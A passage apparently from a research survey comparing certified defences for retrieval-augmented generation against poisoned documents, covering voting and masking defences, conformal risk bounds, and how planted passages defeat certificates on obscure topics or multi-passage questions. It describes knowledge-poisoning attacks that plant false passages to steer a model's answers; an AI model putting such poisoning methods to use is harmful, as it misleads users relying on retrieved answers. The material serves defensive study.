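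Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that it does, but don't prove it. They also acknowledge that a majority vote over several top documents loses the guarantee of the earlier method they adapted, which would require retrieving only one document. RAGPart's counting argument therefore depends on an unproved assumption. RAGMask, which hides parts of each document in turn and removes those that raise the document's score suspiciously, is supported only by measurements.

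Neither defence can stop a plainly written false statement, such as one that names Berlin as the capital of France. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can.

### Bounds on average risk

*C-RAG* (2024) offers a different kind of guarantee, an upper limit on a system's average failure rate. It uses a method called conformal risk analysis. The developer measures the failure rate on a sample of calibration questions, and the method uses the result to calculate a limit for new questions. This limit holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%.

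A simple bound of this type shows how it works. Suppose a system gets 12% of 1,000 calibration questions wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the true failure rate is at most

$$0.12 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2\times 1000}} \approx 0.159$$

with 95% confidence, provided that new questions and their documents come from the same distribution as the calibration sample.

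An attacker breaks that condition by changing the documents. *C-RAG* extends the analysis to distribution shifts after calibration, but any such bound has to limit the size of the shift. An attacker could also succeed every time on one question about a particular company while the average stays within the 15.9% limit. RobustRAG's certificate for a single question holds against every planted passage, without assuming how likely each one is.

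A developer worried about ordinary retrieval errors may find the average more useful. It can cover long lists of mixed-quality documents without assuming that several of them independently contain the answer.

### Where the certificates stop

The worst-case certificates hold only up to a stated number of corrupted passages, and the proof does not keep the attacker within that number. If all five passages that Zou and colleagues' attack typically plants reached the top ten, RobustRAG would certify nothing. Something else has to enforce the limit, such as a search engine that is hard to manipulate or rules about who can add documents.

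The protection a certificate gives depends on the number of useful genuine passages, not on the total. If seven of ten passages are off-topic and three give the opening year of the Harwick Bridge, three planted passages are enough to match them. For an obscure bridge with one reliable page, a single planted passage is enough, so the certificates give the least protection on obscure topics, where a model most needs retrieval. Once the planted evidence matches or outnumbers the genuine evidence, the system is back in the two-world situation, where no rule can reliably pick the right answer from the passages alone.

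Isolation also causes trouble when the answer depends on several passages. Suppose the question is who was mayor when the bridge opened. One passage gives the year and another lists the mayors by date. The model should answer "I don't know" from each passage alone, and both RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG would discard them. Larger groups help only if the two passages fall into the same group, and larger groups also leave fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of three make only four groups. On RealtimeQA, groups of three removed the seven-point loss of clean accuracy that decoding aggregation had caused for Mistral, but certified accuracy fell.

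Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and defending each separately. They haven't tested this, and certified accuracy would probably fall with every step. If two steps were each certified 38% of the time, independently, both would be certified only about 14% of the time.

Isolation had a mixed effect on clean accuracy in Tan and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, whose questions are supposed to need several passages. With Mistral, RobustRAG scored 57%, slightly above the undefended system's 55%, but with Vicuna-7B it scored 44%, below the undefended system's 55%. Some of these questions may be answerable from one passage or from memory.

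### Could adversarial training raise certified accuracy?

Certification by voting works with any model, so a developer could fine-tune the generator and then compute the certificates again. If the model answered better from single passages, the correct answer would win by a larger lead. Suppose the attacker can plant two passages, and the other eight, all genuine, produce four votes for 1931, two for 1928 and two abstentions. The lead is two, but a certificate requires a lead of more than two. If training turned the two wrong guesses into "I don't know", the lead would be four and the answer would be certified.

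But the certificate doesn't reflect a model's ability to resist false passages, which is the main skill that adversarial training teaches. It assumes that a planted passage always produces the vote the attacker wants. A model that resists 90% of false passages therefore gets the same certificate as one that is misled by all of them, if both give the same answers from genuine passages. This is also true for larger groups of passages, because the certificate counts any group with a planted passage as lost.

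The useful skills are reading a single genuine passage correctly and abstaining when it doesn't help. ATM's initial tuning trains the first skill by including an exercise in answering from a single document. RetRobust could weaken the second, because it trains the model to answer from memory when the passage is irrelevant. This adds correct votes if the model's memory is right, but if it is wrong, several irrelevant passages could all produce the same wrong answer, which would narrow the correct answer's lead or reverse it. Reinforcement learning that rewards only exact matches could also weaken abstention, since Yang and colleagues found that it made search agents much less likely to decline to answer.

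Xiang and colleagues didn't test adversarial training inside RobustRAG. They mention fine-tuning as future work, mainly to reduce computation by removing the worked examples from the prompt. They also expect RobustRAG to benefit from better models and from other fine-tuned systems. A direct test would fine-tune one model on genuine and irrelevant passages, with "I don't know" as the target for the irrelevant ones, and a second model on the same data plus adversarial passages. Comparing the two models' certified accuracy would show whether training on adversarial passages improves it. This training could still improve accuracy under real attacks on questions that have no certificate, so the test should measure that separately.
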